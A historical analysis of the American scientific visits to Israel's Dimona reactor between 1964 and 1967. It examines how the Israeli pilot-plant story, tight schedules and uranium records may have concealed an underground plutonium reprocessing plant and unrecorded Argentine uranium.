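Their reasons were that the centre was costing some $60 million, about 20 per cent more than planned, and that France had supplied 150 grams of plutonium for experiments. At a farewell dinner on Sunday, Katchalski repeated both reasons and said France had promised further small amounts. He still hoped Israel would build the plant in a year or two because it would be useful for training.

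The reasons fitted what the Israelis had said in 1961, that they wanted the pilot plant partly to obtain plutonium for research. The 150 grams was less than the plant would have produced in a year. Still, a project over budget could sensibly drop the plant if it was getting plutonium from a friendly country.

The French plutonium also gave Dimona a reason to have a plutonium laboratory. Without it, visitors might have wondered why a site that had given up extracting plutonium was preparing to work with it. The team found the laboratory "very well equipped", with sealed glove boxes, furnaces, X-ray equipment and its own ventilation filters. It was due to open in March, and Pratt's staff apparently meant to limit each room to 20 grams of plutonium at a time.

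Other parts of the site were harder to reconcile with a modest research program. Dimona's uranium plant and a planned plant at the Oron phosphate mines would together be able to produce 50 to 60 tons of uranium metal a year, which the team calculated was five or six times what the reactor would need under the stated plans. The cooling pond could probably hold about six full reactor loads of used fuel. The Israelis said that they had bought the smallest furnace on the market for one stage of the process, that they wanted to be self-sufficient, and that they had expected uranium to become more valuable. Each reason was plausible, but the site had ample capacity for making fuel and storing it after use, and apparently none for reprocessing it. The team recommended that the next visitors look more closely at uranium production, where the excess capacity was visible.

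The Israelis showed the visitors the concrete cell intended for the pilot plant. It was behind steel doors about 15 feet high in the decontamination and filtration building, next to the reactor on its western side. The Israelis said they were using the cell for storage, and boxes and crated equipment filled it "so far as it was possible to see".

The Americans could not see the back of the room or most of its floor. They did not record asking anyone to move a crate or say what the crates contained. They still had many buildings to visit, and a storeroom full of crates fit what they had just heard.

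### The same room in 1965 and 1966

The next team walked through the building in January 1965 but did not visit the room. In the report that Brown forwarded to Congress, the team wrote that the cell was "said to be in use" for storing ventilation filters. Staebler and McClelland had both seen the crates a year earlier, but the report doesn't mention them or explain where the equipment had gone. The team found no evidence that the pilot plant existed or that anyone still planned it, but this finding was weak because they had not looked inside the room.

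In April 1966 a team finally went inside the room. It estimated that the room was 20 feet wide, 40 feet long and possibly 18 feet high, and found air filters and other supplies. According to the Atomic Energy Commission report, the room was "too small to enclose hot cells of any consequence". The same team had just seen two new cells at the Soreq reactor centre, each about 14 feet square with concrete shielding four feet thick. If 14 feet was the inside measurement, one of those cells with its walls would have been 22 feet across, wider than the room at Dimona. The team thought even the Soreq cells could hold only a very small separation plant.

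The inspection's conclusion about the room was correct, but the Israelis had never said the room could hold a plant that handled more than one kilogram a day. Reprocessing the reactor's whole fuel load every six months required a plant that could handle about 46 kilograms a day. The inspection ruled out a plant of that size only in a room that nobody had claimed was big enough for one.

Over these years the Israelis also grew steadily firmer in saying that they would not build the pilot plant. The table compares what they told each team with Cohen and Burr's dates for the underground plant, which come mainly from French sources.

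| Visit | What the Israelis said about reprocessing at Dimona | The underground plant, by later accounts |
|---|---|---|
| May 1961 | They would build a pilot plant | Part of the original design |
| January 1964 | They had postponed it indefinitely, though Katchalski hoped for it in a year or two | Under construction |
| January 1965 | Pratt doubted that Israel would ever build it | Completed around 1965 |
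| April 1966 | The new director, Tulipman, said there were no plans for any reprocessing plant | Plutonium production began in late 1965 or 1966 |
| April 1967 | They said again that they would not build one | In operation |

The 1967 team accepted this without reservation. The Atomic Energy Commission report on the visit states that there was no reprocessing plant "in existence or under construction" at Dimona.

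### Two awkward conversations in 1964

Towards the end of the 1964 visit, the team went back to a part of the cold laboratories that it had skipped earlier in the day. Chemists in these laboratories tested processes without highly radioactive material. The Israelis were developing reprocessing equipment there, including a small mixer-settler, a tank in which acid and solvent mix and then separate, each carrying different metals. The mixer-settler was about a foot high and could process some 500 grams of uranium a day, half the capacity of the pilot plant.

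The surrounding area was about 50 feet square with a 20-foot ceiling. The Americans asked how Israel would use the space now that it was not going to build the pilot plant. The man showing them the equipment "seemed somewhat surprised". The Americans supposed that news of the decision had not yet spread through the site and that work on separation would continue.

That could be right, but someone developing equipment for a plant might be expected to hear early that his employers had shelved it. Another possibility is that Israel was building the underground plant, so work on separation had never slowed down, and nobody had prepared him for the question. He need not have known about that plant, and may have believed that his mixer-settler was for the pilot plant. Or he may just have been tired, since it was after seven on a Saturday evening. The development area had about three times the floor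 space of the room that the 1966 team measured. That was a reason to ask him what he thought he was working towards, but the report records no such question.

The other conversation, about uranium, was with J. Lavi, the chemical engineer who ran Dimona's uranium metal plant. He had also designed a pilot plant at Haifa that recovered uranium from phosphate. Two of the Americans questioned him closely in English, which he spoke haltingly. He said the Haifa plant dated from 1958 and could produce three tons of uranium a year, which implied that Israel might have about 15 tons of its own.

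This seemed to agitate Pratt, who joined in the questioning. He denied that the plant had ever been able to produce so much and tried to get Lavi to agree. Lavi said he no longer worked with Haifa and did not know its real capacity, but finally put its total output at about three tons. Pratt then announced, "rather dramatically", that he had a letter on his desk from the fertiliser company offering uranium and that he doubted it could deliver even that small amount.

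The difference between 15 tons and three was more than a full load of fuel for the reactor. With the larger amount, Israel could have irradiated a load that appeared in no account shown to the Americans. The Israelis later told the team that about 9½ tons of uranium from all sources was going through the metal plant. The team noted that the Israelis had first had "an opportunity for consultation". The team could not check the figure because the tanks were large and it had to rely on the Israelis for the concentration of the solution.

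Lavi's figure of three tons was probably correct, although some later evidence suggests that he had confused what the plant could make with what it had made. The following day the head of the fertiliser company, A. Goldberg, showed the Americans a small, corroded plant at Haifa. He said it could run only when the company was not making cattle feed, because the solvent left a trace of butanol in the phosphate and cattle refused to eat it. He put total production at about one ton. A year later the 1965 team recorded three tons from Haifa. The plant could make at most a ton a year, so it could not have gone from one ton to three in that time. Goldberg may have counted only production since his company took over the plant.

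Pratt's agitation does not prove that he was hiding uranium, since a director with nothing to hide would also have wanted to correct a fivefold error in front of foreign inspectors. But the exchange supports the team's argument for having several people ask the same questions. The inspectors got an unrehearsed answer from Lavi, and a more careful one after the Israelis had had time to talk.

### How a small admission could protect a large secret

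No known Israeli document shows that officials announced the pilot plant, or later shelved it, to draw attention away from the underground plant. According to the Jewish Virtual Library, Eshkol raised the danger of discovery with ministers on 6 September 1963, four months before the visit. Cohen and Burr write that Dimona's staff spent weeks before each visit making the deception believable, but they do not say that the pilot plant was part of it. They also leave it out when they explain, in their 2021 article, why the Americans failed. They blame French secrecy, weak rules for the visits, too much trust in the story about nuclear power, and a failure to imagine how far Israel would go.

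Israel may well have intended at first to build the pilot plant. Engineers often build a small version of a chemical plant before a large one, and Israel did construct a room for it. The claim that the pilot plant served as a decoy is an inference from the team reports, and it could have misled the visitors even if nobody had planned that.

The pilot plant gave the Israelis an innocent explanation for their trained staff and for equipment such as the mixer-settler and parts of the waste system. The 1965 team wrote that the waste plant's designers had allowed for small quantities of fission products from the pilot plant. If Israel had denied any interest in separating plutonium, a single piece of laboratory equipment could have exposed the lie, much as the reactor's dome had shown that the site was not a textile plant.

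It also gave the Americans something definite to check. They wanted to know whether Dimona had a reprocessing plant, and the Israelis could show them the room where one was supposed to go. An empty or cluttered room showed only that Israel had not built the plant it had told them about, though it seemed to answer their question.

The Israelis also made a bomb seem further off by describing the project as postponed. The 1965 team thought Israel could put a small plant inside an existing building within about two years, and asked the next visitors to look for signs of construction. This was a sensible precaution in case Israel started building a plant later, but it was not much use for finding the plant that already existed.

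The admission carried some risk for Israel because it confirmed that Israelis wanted to learn reprocessing. The 1964 team saw "a good possibility" that Israel would eventually install the pilot plant. But the Americans would probably have asked about reprocessing anyway, because they knew that a weapons program needed it.

To discover the deception, visitors would have had to look for signs of activity too large for the declared plant. A plant handling 46 kilograms a day needs far more acid, solvent and trained operators than one handling a single kilogram. Another look at the room could not have revealed the difference, but purchasing and staffing records might have.

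Even the embassy's science attaché, Robert Webber, who was more suspicious of Dimona than the visiting scientists, did not find the underground plant. In November 1965 he told State Department officials that Dimona had a "semi-pilot" installation, which the documents' editors take to mean a reprocessing installation. According to the Jewish Virtual Library, he saw "no sign" of a full separation plant there but believed that Israel was working on one "somewhere and somehow".

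## The 1965 visit and the account of a centre short of money

In October 1964 Eshkol asked President Lyndon Johnson to put off the next visit to Dimona until after Israel's elections of November 1965. The last team had left in January 1964, so the site would have gone nearly two years without an American visit. Johnson insisted on an earlier date, and three American scientists spent Saturday 30 January 1965 at Dimona. The Israelis told them that the centre was short of money and that the government was losing interest in it.

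### Eshkol's request for a delay

The American embassy had been trying since late September to arrange a visit for October. Eshkol put it off, then bypassed the embassy and sent Johnson a message through Myer Feldman, a White House adviser. According to the Jewish Virtual Library, Eshkol feared that news of a visit would leak and damage him politically. He also assured Johnson, perhaps jokingly, that there was "no possibility" of converting the reactor to military use in so short a time.

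Government specialists met later that month to work out what Israel could do by January 1966. Their assessment, attached to the State Department's *Israel's Request to Defer Inspection of the Dimona Reactor* (1964), found that the reactor could make 6 to 12 kilograms of plutonium, enough for one or two test devices. The specialists thought Israel still lacked a reprocessing plant, and did not know it was already building one. They estimated that a full-sized plant would take about two years and $20 million to build, so if Israel had started just after the January 1964 visit, it could have one working by early 1966.

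Averell Harriman, the under secretary of state for political affairs, called the proposed gap "highly dangerous". He also doubted Eshkol's reason for wanting it. Ben-Gurion had been the first to accept visits, and his ally Shimon Peres, the deputy defence minister, had taken part in the decision. Harriman therefore found it hard to believe that cabinet hard-liners could attack Eshkol over the visits.

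Cohen and Burr think Harriman was wrong about this. Eshkol was in the middle of a bitter break with Ben-Gurion, and work on the underground plant would continue whether or not the Americans came. Later events suggest Eshkol had reason to worry. In March 1965 the *New York Times* reported the January visit, and a columnist loyal to Ben-Gurion soon told Israeli readers that Ben-Gurion had resisted regular visits and Eshkol had given in.

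Johnson adopted a compromise that Barbour, his ambassador, had suggested. The Americans would visit within a month or two. In return, they would postpone the following visit until after the election and wait until then to tell Egypt's president, Nasser, what they had found. Eshkol chose the last weekend of January and remarked that "we cannot build a nuclear weapon in two months".

### Two days become one

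On 14 December the State Department told Barbour to ask for two full days on site, with access to every facility and its operating records. The team was also to measure for itself what the reactor had produced and check where any plutonium was. Eshkol refused in early January. He said these terms would turn the visit into an inspection and raise questions of Israeli sovereignty, and that the Americans had to come as "invited guests". He offered a visit from Friday noon to Saturday evening. Cohen and Burr point out that Washington did not press him further.

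Before they left, the scientists heard that Israel had agreed to give them whatever time they needed, according to *Briefing of Dimona Inspection Team* (Davies, 1965). They were to stay longer if Friday noon to late Saturday evening was not enough. Eshkol's answer to Barbour, as Cohen and Burr describe it, included no such promise.

The Israelis kept to the Friday start but scheduled a trip to the phosphate mines at Oron that afternoon instead of a visit to Dimona. The team asked to move the Oron trip to Sunday, but Igal Talmi, a physicist acting as Eshkol's representative, urged it to keep to the program so that fewer people would learn the purpose of the visit.

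When the Americans reached Dimona on Saturday morning, the public relations officer told them they could not take photographs. Two of them were wearing cameras, which went into the trunk of the car. The Israelis then presented a typed schedule in English, marked "SECRET". The team managed to change some of it, according to the report Brown forwarded to Congress.

| | Israeli plan | What happened |
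|---|---|---|
| Arrival at Dimona | 9 a.m. | Shortly after 7.30 a.m. |
| Uranium metal plant | Not on the schedule | The team added it |
| Fuel element plant | Not on the schedule | The team added it |
| Lunch | 90 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Evening session | None | None; the team left at about 6 p.m. |

With a nine o'clock start, a long lunch and the same finishing time, the team would have had about seven and a half working hours. It negotiated ten. In that time it saw eleven plants and buildings, which left less than an hour for each, including walking time.

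Many of Dimona's scientists had prepared long talks about their projects. During one of these, Talmi made clear he did not want the visit to run into the evening. After that the Americans had to cut speakers off, "sometimes rather rudely". They still missed the analytical wings of the hot and cold laboratories and the room meant for the pilot plant. They also missed one of the four plutonium rooms, which had equipment for turning plutonium compounds into metal, a step needed to make a bomb. No American team had yet seen the workshops.

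A full timetable could protect a secret without the hosts having to deny access to any room. Every talk on metallurgy took time the visitors could have spent looking around, and as guests they could hardly complain of being told too much. The talks may still have been sincere, since some of the speakers had published in American journals and would naturally have wanted to discuss their work with American colleagues. The Israelis' refusal to stay late is harder to explain innocently, because in 1964 they had let the tour continue past seven in the evening.

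The Americans also passed up a chance for more time at Dimona. On Sunday morning Webber, the embassy's science attaché, told them that Barbour was ready to ask for it if they considered it essential. Their report does not mention accepting the offer. They spent an hour and a half going over their findings with Pratt at their hotel, made a short trip to Jerusalem and left that evening, exactly four days after landing. They had spent about 11 per cent of that time at Dimona.

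### What the team had been told to look for

Davies had listed recent developments that worried Washington. American officials understood that Israel had secretly expanded Dimona since the last visit and believed the French technicians had left. There were also reports of unexplained work in a nearby crater, Hamakhtesh Haqatan.

The team found about 40 foreigners still on site, 18 of them working on the reactor. The only new construction it saw was an open storage shelter and the unfinished footings of an extension to the waste disposal building. The Israelis said the extension was for offices, and the footings did not seem designed to carry heavy shielding walls.

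The Americans used some deception of their own to ask about the crater. They spent two days showing a casual interest in the geology of the desert, and the Israelis drove them to Oron through a larger crater. The Americans could then ask about the smaller one without seeming to care much, and none of the Israelis seemed sensitive about it. The team therefore had answers to several of the rumours, but only those about things above ground.

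### A bitter director and idle plants

The Americans expected to see a uranium recovery plant under construction at Oron, because the Israelis had described one in 1964, but nobody had started building it. Talmi and escort officer Gilboa blamed a proposed nuclear power station for desalinating seawater, which Israel and the United States were studying together. Some people in the Israeli government, allegedly including Eshkol, expected American help to halve the price of the station. The station would probably use slightly enriched uranium, so the government had become less interested in natural uranium reactors like Dimona's. Talmi and Gilboa advised the team to ask Pratt about it at dinner that evening, and warned that he was "bitter" and "outspoken".

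Pratt complained that the national water company, Mekorot, was dominating the desalination project and that nobody from Dimona was working on it any longer. He had asked for five million Israeli pounds for research in the year beginning in April, and had heard only that he would get less. Running the centre, with its 1,300 employees, would cost another 26 million. He doubted that he could keep scientists happy in the desert without interesting research, and said he might have to shut down the reactor. Bergmann, who had drawn up Dimona's research program, had offered to resign as chairman of Israel's Atomic Energy Commission.

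The next day, the team saw signs that fitted this account. In the first section of the uranium metal plant, the pumps were wrapped in plastic and the floor was clean and dry. Lavi, who ran the plant, said it now had five operators instead of the usual 40 to 45. The fuel plant had stopped work on 1 January and kept only 10 of its roughly 40 staff. It had made 161 slugs, the canned pieces of uranium that make up a fuel element, and about 40 per cent of them were defective.

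### How much of this was true

The desalination project was real, and Johnson had discussed it with Eshkol in June 1964. Bergmann had also voiced his complaints openly in private conversations with American officials, according to *Implications of the 1965 Dimona Inspection Findings* (Hughes, 1965), a State Department intelligence memo. He wanted Israel to desalinate water with natural uranium reactors, partly because these could also make a lot of plutonium outside international safeguards.

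The two plants really were at least partly idle that day. If the Israelis had shut them down to impress the visitors, it is odd that they left both off the schedule. They may have guessed that the Americans would insist on seeing the plants anyway, but the simpler explanation is that they thought there was nothing to see.

Shutting the plants also did little to delay a weapons program. The government specialists had estimated in October that the fuel plant, once running, could make a full load for the reactor in two or three months. In January Dimona had about 440 usable slugs in store, out of the 835 needed for a full load. Israel would have to restart the plant to replace the whole load, so the team asked the next visitors to check whether it had done so.

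Pratt's remark about closing the reactor is the hardest part to believe. The reactor had been running a full-power test since 7 December and had produced about 1,640 megawatt-days in all, so its fuel already contained roughly 1.6 kilograms of plutonium. The underground plant that was to extract the plutonium was nearly finished. As director, Pratt must have known about the plant, and he can hardly have expected the government to abandon the reactor at that point.

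He may have been sincere about the research budget. Money for research and money for weapons need not have come from the same source, and a government that cared mainly about plutonium might well have neglected Dimona's scientists. The lack of experiments at the reactor, which the team attributed partly to broken cooling equipment, would also be expected if the reactor's main purpose was to make plutonium. The site did have money for a new electric fence with a lethal voltage, which the Israelis said was a precaution against sabotage.

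Some moments of the visit look rehearsed. Talmi and Gilboa had prepared the visitors for Pratt's bitterness before they met him. At the end of the metal plant tour, Pratt asked Lavi to consider making some uranium oxide for an experimental program, and the team noted that he spoke in English. He may have wanted the Americans to hear the request, or he may have used English just to be polite.

Cohen and Burr write in the Jewish Virtual Library that the impression of paralysis may well have been part of the deception plan. Two months later they called the slowdown "real enough", but said it supported the cover story of a civilian centre. The second view fits the evidence better, because they cite no Israeli document showing that anyone staged the slowdown, and Israel could have benefited from it without staging anything. Real idle plants and a real quarrel over money would have stood up to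 checking better than invented ones.

### Foreign uranium and used fuel

Pratt said the metal plant was closing because he had no more uranium concentrate to process. One of the Americans replied that Israel had ordered about 80 tons from abroad, according to a trade journal. Davies's briefing paper had given the same figure and named Argentina as the seller, but the team did not mention Argentina to the Israelis.

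Pratt said that Israel's Atomic Energy Commission handled purchases. Talmi said he knew nothing about the order and promised to find someone who did. At lunch he reported that he had spoken to Moshe Bitan, who headed the American desk at the Foreign Ministry. Bitan had ruled the question "outside the scope of this visit" and suggested using diplomatic channels. The team followed his suggestion and consulted Webber that night in his car, presumably to avoid being overheard. By morning Barbour had decided to wait for instructions from Washington, so the Americans left Israel without an answer.

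This limited what the team's uranium accounting could prove. The team had checked records, asked different people and counted some of the material, and had traced about 24.3 of the 25 tonnes it knew Dimona had received. That was a good result for one day, but it covered only the uranium the Israelis had told the team about. Hughes put the Argentine purchase at 100 tons of uranium oxide, enough to fill the reactor about ten times. Later teams asked where it had gone.

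Pratt was more willing to talk about the used fuel. He confirmed the first load would go back to France for reprocessing, but he seemed to have no detailed plan for sending it. The Israelis had not decided how long to let it cool or worked out the cost of transport. They did not know whether it would go to Marcoule in France or Mol in Belgium. When the team asked what would happen to the plutonium, Pratt said this was a question of policy.

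One of the Americans suggested that cooling the fuel for four years would make it cheaper to move. Pratt agreed that Dimona had the space, but said he was afraid of an air attack and did not want to keep much used fuel there. The fear was reasonable, but the storage pond had racks for 960 elements, far more than the 167 the reactor held. His answer also gave Israel a reason to move fuel out early, so a later team that found some missing might have assumed it had gone to France.

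Pratt also spoke only of the first load. According to Hughes, French safeguards apparently covered only that load as well.

### Five reasons for doubt

The team concluded that the visit had been a "satisfactory basis" for judging what was happening at Dimona. It saw no near-term possibility of a weapons program there. It also thought the site had excellent potential for producing plutonium and recommended further visits at least once a year.

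Within a week the White House had a draft of these findings, with a covering memo from the State Department's executive secretary. Read (1965), in *Dimona Inspection and Need to Implement Initiative to Prevent Nuclear Proliferation*, warned that Israel might have managed to conceal a decision to develop nuclear weapons. He gave five reasons:

- Israel had hidden the reactor from the United States for about two years.
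- It had not given the team enough time at Dimona or arranged visits to planned related facilities.
- It had refused to discuss buying uranium abroad.
- It was acquiring French missiles that could carry either conventional or nuclear warheads.
- Israeli officials had made statements suggesting that their military plans included nuclear weapons.

None of these doubts came from anything the team had seen inside Dimona's buildings, so a report that found nothing wrong there could not remove them. Two concerned how the Israelis had run the visit. Read asked for permission to start negotiating international safeguards on all of Israel's nuclear sites.

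But the same memo said that the findings allowed Washington to grant Eshkol's request to postpone the next visit until after the election. The scientists had recommended an interval of no more than a year, but the next team arrived fourteen months later, in April 1966. Robert Komer, who handled the Middle East on the White House staff, found the report reassuring. He also thought that Israel might be planning to make weapons somewhere else because it knew the Americans were watching Dimona.

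By late March the United States was reassuring France. In a telegram published as the State Department's *Memorandum Assuring France There Are No Nuclear Weapons In Israel* (1965), it said that Israel was not making nuclear weapons but might be able to before long.

### Kissinger and Webber

On the night before the visit, the team stayed in the same hotel in Beersheba as Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor who had advised Kennedy. Someone telephoned Talmi to warn him that Kissinger was there with two newspaper reporters. Talmi seemed relieved to learn that none of the scientists knew Kissinger, and passed this on by telephone. He may have been worried mainly about the reporters, since the visit was secret.

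Kissinger had been hearing an account very different from Pratt's. On 1 February, according to the Jewish Virtual Library, he told American diplomats in Tel Aviv that Israeli scientists were now sure their country needed nuclear weapons and that they could build them, though in 1962 they had been unsure on both points. He strongly believed that Israel had already started building nuclear weapons.

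He was right about where Israel was heading, but his evidence came from conversations, and he may have heard what Peres wanted him to hear. Cohen and Burr suspect that Peres chose at least some of the scientists he met. Israel had a reason to encourage his view, because Eshkol had argued to Johnson for months that Egypt should be left guessing about Dimona. The government could benefit if American inspectors thought the site was harmless while a well-connected strategist thought the opposite.

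In April, Webber set out his reasoning in *Current status* (1965), a study for Washington by the U.S. Embassy in Tel Aviv. Israel's best-equipped research institutes had cost a little under $100,000 per scientist. Dimona had cost about $60 million, so at that rate it should have had about 600 scientists. Webber guessed that only 40 of the country's roughly 200 nuclear specialists worked there, which comes to $1.5 million each.

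Webber called Dimona a "colossal blunder" as a research centre. He doubted that a country with so little to spare would have wasted its money like this, and the spending made more sense if Israel wanted to be able to build a bomb quickly. He listed nine things a country needed before it could test a bomb. Israel had completed or nearly completed seven, and lacked only a reprocessing plant and a test site. He thought it could test a device in 1968 if it decided to go ahead at once.

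This argument was strong because Webber based it on figures for the whole country, which would have been hard to disguise for a tour, rather than on what the Israelis chose to show. High spending still could not prove a military purpose, since governments do build extravagant laboratories. Webber was more cautious than Kissinger in his conclusion. He saw no evidence that Israel had decided to make weapons, and he shared the inspectors' mistake about the missing plant. In November he told State Department officials that the visits would be more useful if the Americans came more often and had better access to records of where uranium went.

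Hughes's analysts read Webber's study but accepted that Dimona had slowed down, and tried to explain why. The reactor could produce plutonium for at most two weapons a year, so a country that wanted an arsenal would have to start early and keep going, which Israel did not seem to be doing. They wondered whether Israel had decided that Dimona was too small to be useful, and whether France might have agreed to supply warheads for the new missiles if an Arab country got the bomb. They admitted they had no evidence for this. James Spain, who sent the memo to the embassy in Tel Aviv, wrote that he hoped "we are not living with Alice in Wonderland". The analysts had guessed that France was still helping Israel, but not that a French company had built a reprocessing plant under Dimona.

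## The 1966 and 1967 visits: uranium counted, samples refused

The next American team visited Dimona on Saturday 2 April 1966, from 8:00 a.m. to 6:45 p.m. Tulipman had replaced Pratt as director in January, after many of the scientific staff had left or threatened to leave. The three Americans wrote that they had "complete access to facilities and information", and they spent much of the day checking where Dimona's uranium was. A year later another team asked to wipe some surfaces to test for traces of plutonium, and the Israelis refused.

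### Forty-one tonnes of uranium

For its material balance, the team compared the amount of uranium Dimona had received with the amount the team could find or trace. A shortfall might have meant that someone had taken uranium. The team took the amount received from what it believed were "almost surely the original records". France had supplied 17.56 tonnes of uranium as 1,878 finished slugs and another 20.4 tonnes as concentrate, which is partly refined ore. The phosphate works at Haifa had supplied 3 tonnes. These deliveries totalled 40.96 tonnes, and the team accounted for 40.98.

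The two totals matched to within 20 kilograms, but the team had not checked everything equally well. The Atomic Energy Commission report on the 1966 visit marks most items as counted, observed or not observed. Added up, they come to:

| How the team checked it | What it was | Tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Counted | Used slugs in the pool; ingots and slugs in the fuel plant | 9.51 |
| Saw but did not count | Ingots, slag, scrap and metal being processed | 12.10 |
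| Could not see, because the reactor was running | 835 slugs | 7.81 |
| Did not see | 898 slugs stored in the reactor building; laboratory stocks, waste and losses | 11.56 |

The Americans counted the uranium carefully. They found 178 used slugs in the pool, glowing with Cerenkov radiation, the blue light that intensely radioactive material produces in water. Two more had gone for examination, which accounted for all 180 that the reactor had discharged. The team also did a "lift" test, presumably picking pieces up to feel whether they were as heavy as uranium.

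But the visitors counted less than a quarter of the uranium and relied on the records for nearly half. The largest item they did not see was the 898 slugs in the reactor building, more than a full load for the reactor. The report doesn't explain why nobody looked at them. There is no evidence that Israel had already irradiated those slugs for six months and reprocessed them, but doing so would have yielded about 4 kilograms of plutonium, and the records would still have balanced.

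### What the balance could miss

By counting, the visitors could tell whether someone had removed recorded uranium, but not what would arrive after they left. In January 1965, Pratt had told the previous team that he had no more concentrate to process. According to the report that Brown forwarded, he also said the Israelis had not discussed buying a second reactor load from France.

The 1966 records show that 678 French slugs and 10.4 tonnes of French concentrate reached Dimona in March 1965. Together they contained nearly 17 tonnes of uranium, enough to fill the reactor twice. It is hard to believe the director didn't know about such a large delivery a few weeks before it came. The 1966 team thought all the French concentrate had probably come to Israel in one shipment and that half of it had waited in "some other storage area". If so, Israel already had a uranium store that no American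 team had visited.

The balance also measured uranium, when the inspectors needed to account for plutonium. Six months in the reactor turns only about a tenth of one per cent of the uranium into anything else. Israel could have reprocessed a load, kept the plutonium and cast the recovered uranium into new slugs. Inspectors weighing the uranium would have found almost nothing missing.

The biggest weakness was that the team could only balance uranium that the Israelis had entered in the books.

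### The uranium from Argentina

Israel had bought a large amount of uranium that did not appear in Dimona's records. According to the National Security Archive's *The Israel-Argentina Yellowcake Connection* (2013), Argentina agreed in late 1963 to sell Israel at least 80 tons of yellowcake, a concentrate of uranium oxide. France had been holding back supplies because Israel would not promise to buy only from France. Argentina asked for a general promise of peaceful use but did not require reports or inspections.

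Canadian intelligence discovered the sale in the spring of 1964 and told the British. The Canadians were reluctant to tell the Americans, who had refused to share what they had learned on their latest visit to Dimona. The Americans eventually got the report but doubted it until September, when the US Embassy in Argentina (1964) confirmed that the sale was for 100 tons over three years.

Yellowcake is about 85 per cent uranium by weight, so 80 to 100 tons of it contained roughly 70 to 85 tonnes of uranium, about twice the amount recorded in Dimona's books. That uranium would have lasted four or five years at two reactor loads a year.

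When the 1966 team asked about this uranium, Tulipman acted "as though it was the first time he had heard of it". The Americans believed him and were convinced that none of it had reached Dimona. He had been director for only about three months, which made his ignorance a little more plausible. But he had also been in charge of planning Israel's phosphate industry, from which the country hoped to extract uranium. The 1965 report cites a 1958 paper on extracting uranium co-written by a Tulipman. Someone with that background would probably have heard that Israel had bought more than twenty times as much uranium as Haifa had ever produced.

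In June 1966 the State Department instructed Barbour, the American ambassador, to tell Israel's foreign minister, Abba Eban, that Washington was "generally satisfied" with the visit but wanted to know where the Argentine uranium was. Eban promised to ask. In July he said he would consult the deputy defence minister, Zvi Dinstein, "who keeps the store". The National Security Archive has found no answer from him.

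Bitan, the Foreign Ministry official who had ruled out the question in 1965, suggested that Dimona's staff might not know because such information was for "higher officials". The visiting scientists never met those officials, so they could ask only people who didn't know the answer or could plausibly say they didn't.

The 1967 team asked about it again. Tulipman and de-Shalit, the prime minister's representative, said they knew nothing about it, although Barbour had already raised it with Eban twice. The Israelis also said that Dimona had received no more concentrate. The Americans believed this, but noted that they could not check it without opening every container in the plant, which they did not have time to do.

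### How much plutonium a false logbook could hide

Unrecorded uranium would have been useful to Israel only if it could go through the reactor without the Americans knowing. The reactor's reported output left plenty of unused capacity for this. According to the operating records, it produced 739 MWd in the year after 1 March 1965, or 7.8 per cent of what it could have produced at its full 26 MW. The Israelis said they had run it at 2 to 8 MW for tests and training, and had stopped it for long periods for repairs and alterations.

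At about one gram of plutonium per megawatt-day, 739 MWd gives about 0.7 kilograms. If the reactor had run at 26 MW for 85 per cent of the year, it would have produced about 8,070 MWd and 8 kilograms of plutonium. The 1965 team had estimated the reactor's capacity at 8 to 9 kilograms a year on the same assumptions. False records could therefore have hidden as much as 7 kilograms in a year.

The one-gram figure is fairly reliable. *Plutonium and Tritium Production in Israel's Dimona Reactor, 1964–2020* (Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin, 2021) used a computer model of the reactor and got 0.98 grams for its original fuel. *Israel's Military Plutonium Inventory* (Albright, 2015) used 0.95 to 0.97.

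The 85 per cent figure is less certain. The operators had to shut the reactor down to change fuel. If they did this at least twice a year, Albright doubts that it could have run more than 75 to 80 per cent of the time. At 75 per cent, it would have made about 7 kilograms of plutonium a year.

The reactor may also have been more powerful than the Israelis said. It had three cooling circuits of 13 MW each. Assuming that it never ran below 39 MW, Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin estimate that it produced about 10 kilograms of plutonium a year. The Israelis told the 1965 team that the reactor could "easily" reach 32 MW with only two of the circuits.

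The table uses the more conservative figure of 26 MW for the two periods between visits. The declared output is calculated from the fuel's average burnup for the first period, and from the operating efficiency in the 1967 report for the second.

| Period | Declared output | Plutonium from declared output | Plutonium at 26 MW, 85 per cent of the time | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January 1965 to 2 April 1966 | About 1,730 MWd | 1.7 kg | 9.4 kg | 7.7 kg |
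| 2 April 1966 to 22 April 1967 | About 2,900 MWd | 2.9 kg | 8.5 kg | 5.6 kg |

No known Israeli document explains how the operators might have hidden this much reactor operation. After each visit, they may have moved the declared fuel to the pool and loaded fuel made from unrecorded uranium. Removing each of the 167 fuel elements took an hour to an hour and a half, so emptying the reactor would have taken seven to ten days of continuous work. After some months at full power, the operators could have taken the hidden fuel out, put the declared fuel back and shown the next visitors a logbook listing many repairs. Later reports describe a false control room, which would have supported such a logbook.

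The difficulty with this idea is where Israel would have made the hidden fuel. The 1966 team found the metal plant shut, with sand on the floors and some of the machinery rusting, and the Israelis said it had stopped in November 1965. But the plant could produce about 24 tonnes a year, and it had officially processed only 12 between March and November. It might have handled a few more tonnes in that time, or Israel might have made the fuel elsewhere. Nobody has shown when the Argentine uranium went into the reactor.

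The Americans could have checked the logbook by regularly watching the reactor's cooling towers from outside the site. In 1965 the Israelis had explained that the reactor needed the towers' fans at full power, and that without them it could run at 10 MW, only in winter. Observers might therefore have noticed if the reactor was running at high power when it was supposed to be mostly idle. Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin could tell from steam in a February 2021 satellite photograph that the reactor was still operating.

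The used fuel was also ambiguous. Early in 1966 the operators had removed 33 elements with an average burnup of 530 MWd per tonne, close to the figure of about 400 to 500 that Albright assumes for Israel's weapons plutonium. The Israelis said they were raising the burnup in stages to make sure the fuel did not distort, and that the next batch would probably reach 1,000. This was a sensible way to test new fuel, but it also gave them a civilian reason to remove fuel while its plutonium was still well suited to weapons.

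### A bare possibility of three kilograms

The 1966 team considered whether the Israelis had deceived it and thought this unlikely, but it had two reservations. Israel might have another reactor or a chemical plant elsewhere, so the team wanted American intelligence to watch the whole country. Israel might also run the Argentine uranium through the reactor between visits, and the team wrote that nobody would detect this as long as the reactor's declared use was low.

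In its covering letter to Congress, the Atomic Energy Commission mentioned a "bare possibility" that the reactor had made about 3 kilograms of plutonium since January 1965. It did not explain the figure. Nearly continuous running would have produced about 9 kilograms in that time. The reactor's declared output implied 3.4 kilograms since startup, so perhaps the letter's writer confused the two periods. The low figure made the risk look smaller than it was, because government specialists had estimated in 1964 that a test device would need about 6 kilograms, so 9 would have been enough for one but 3 would not.

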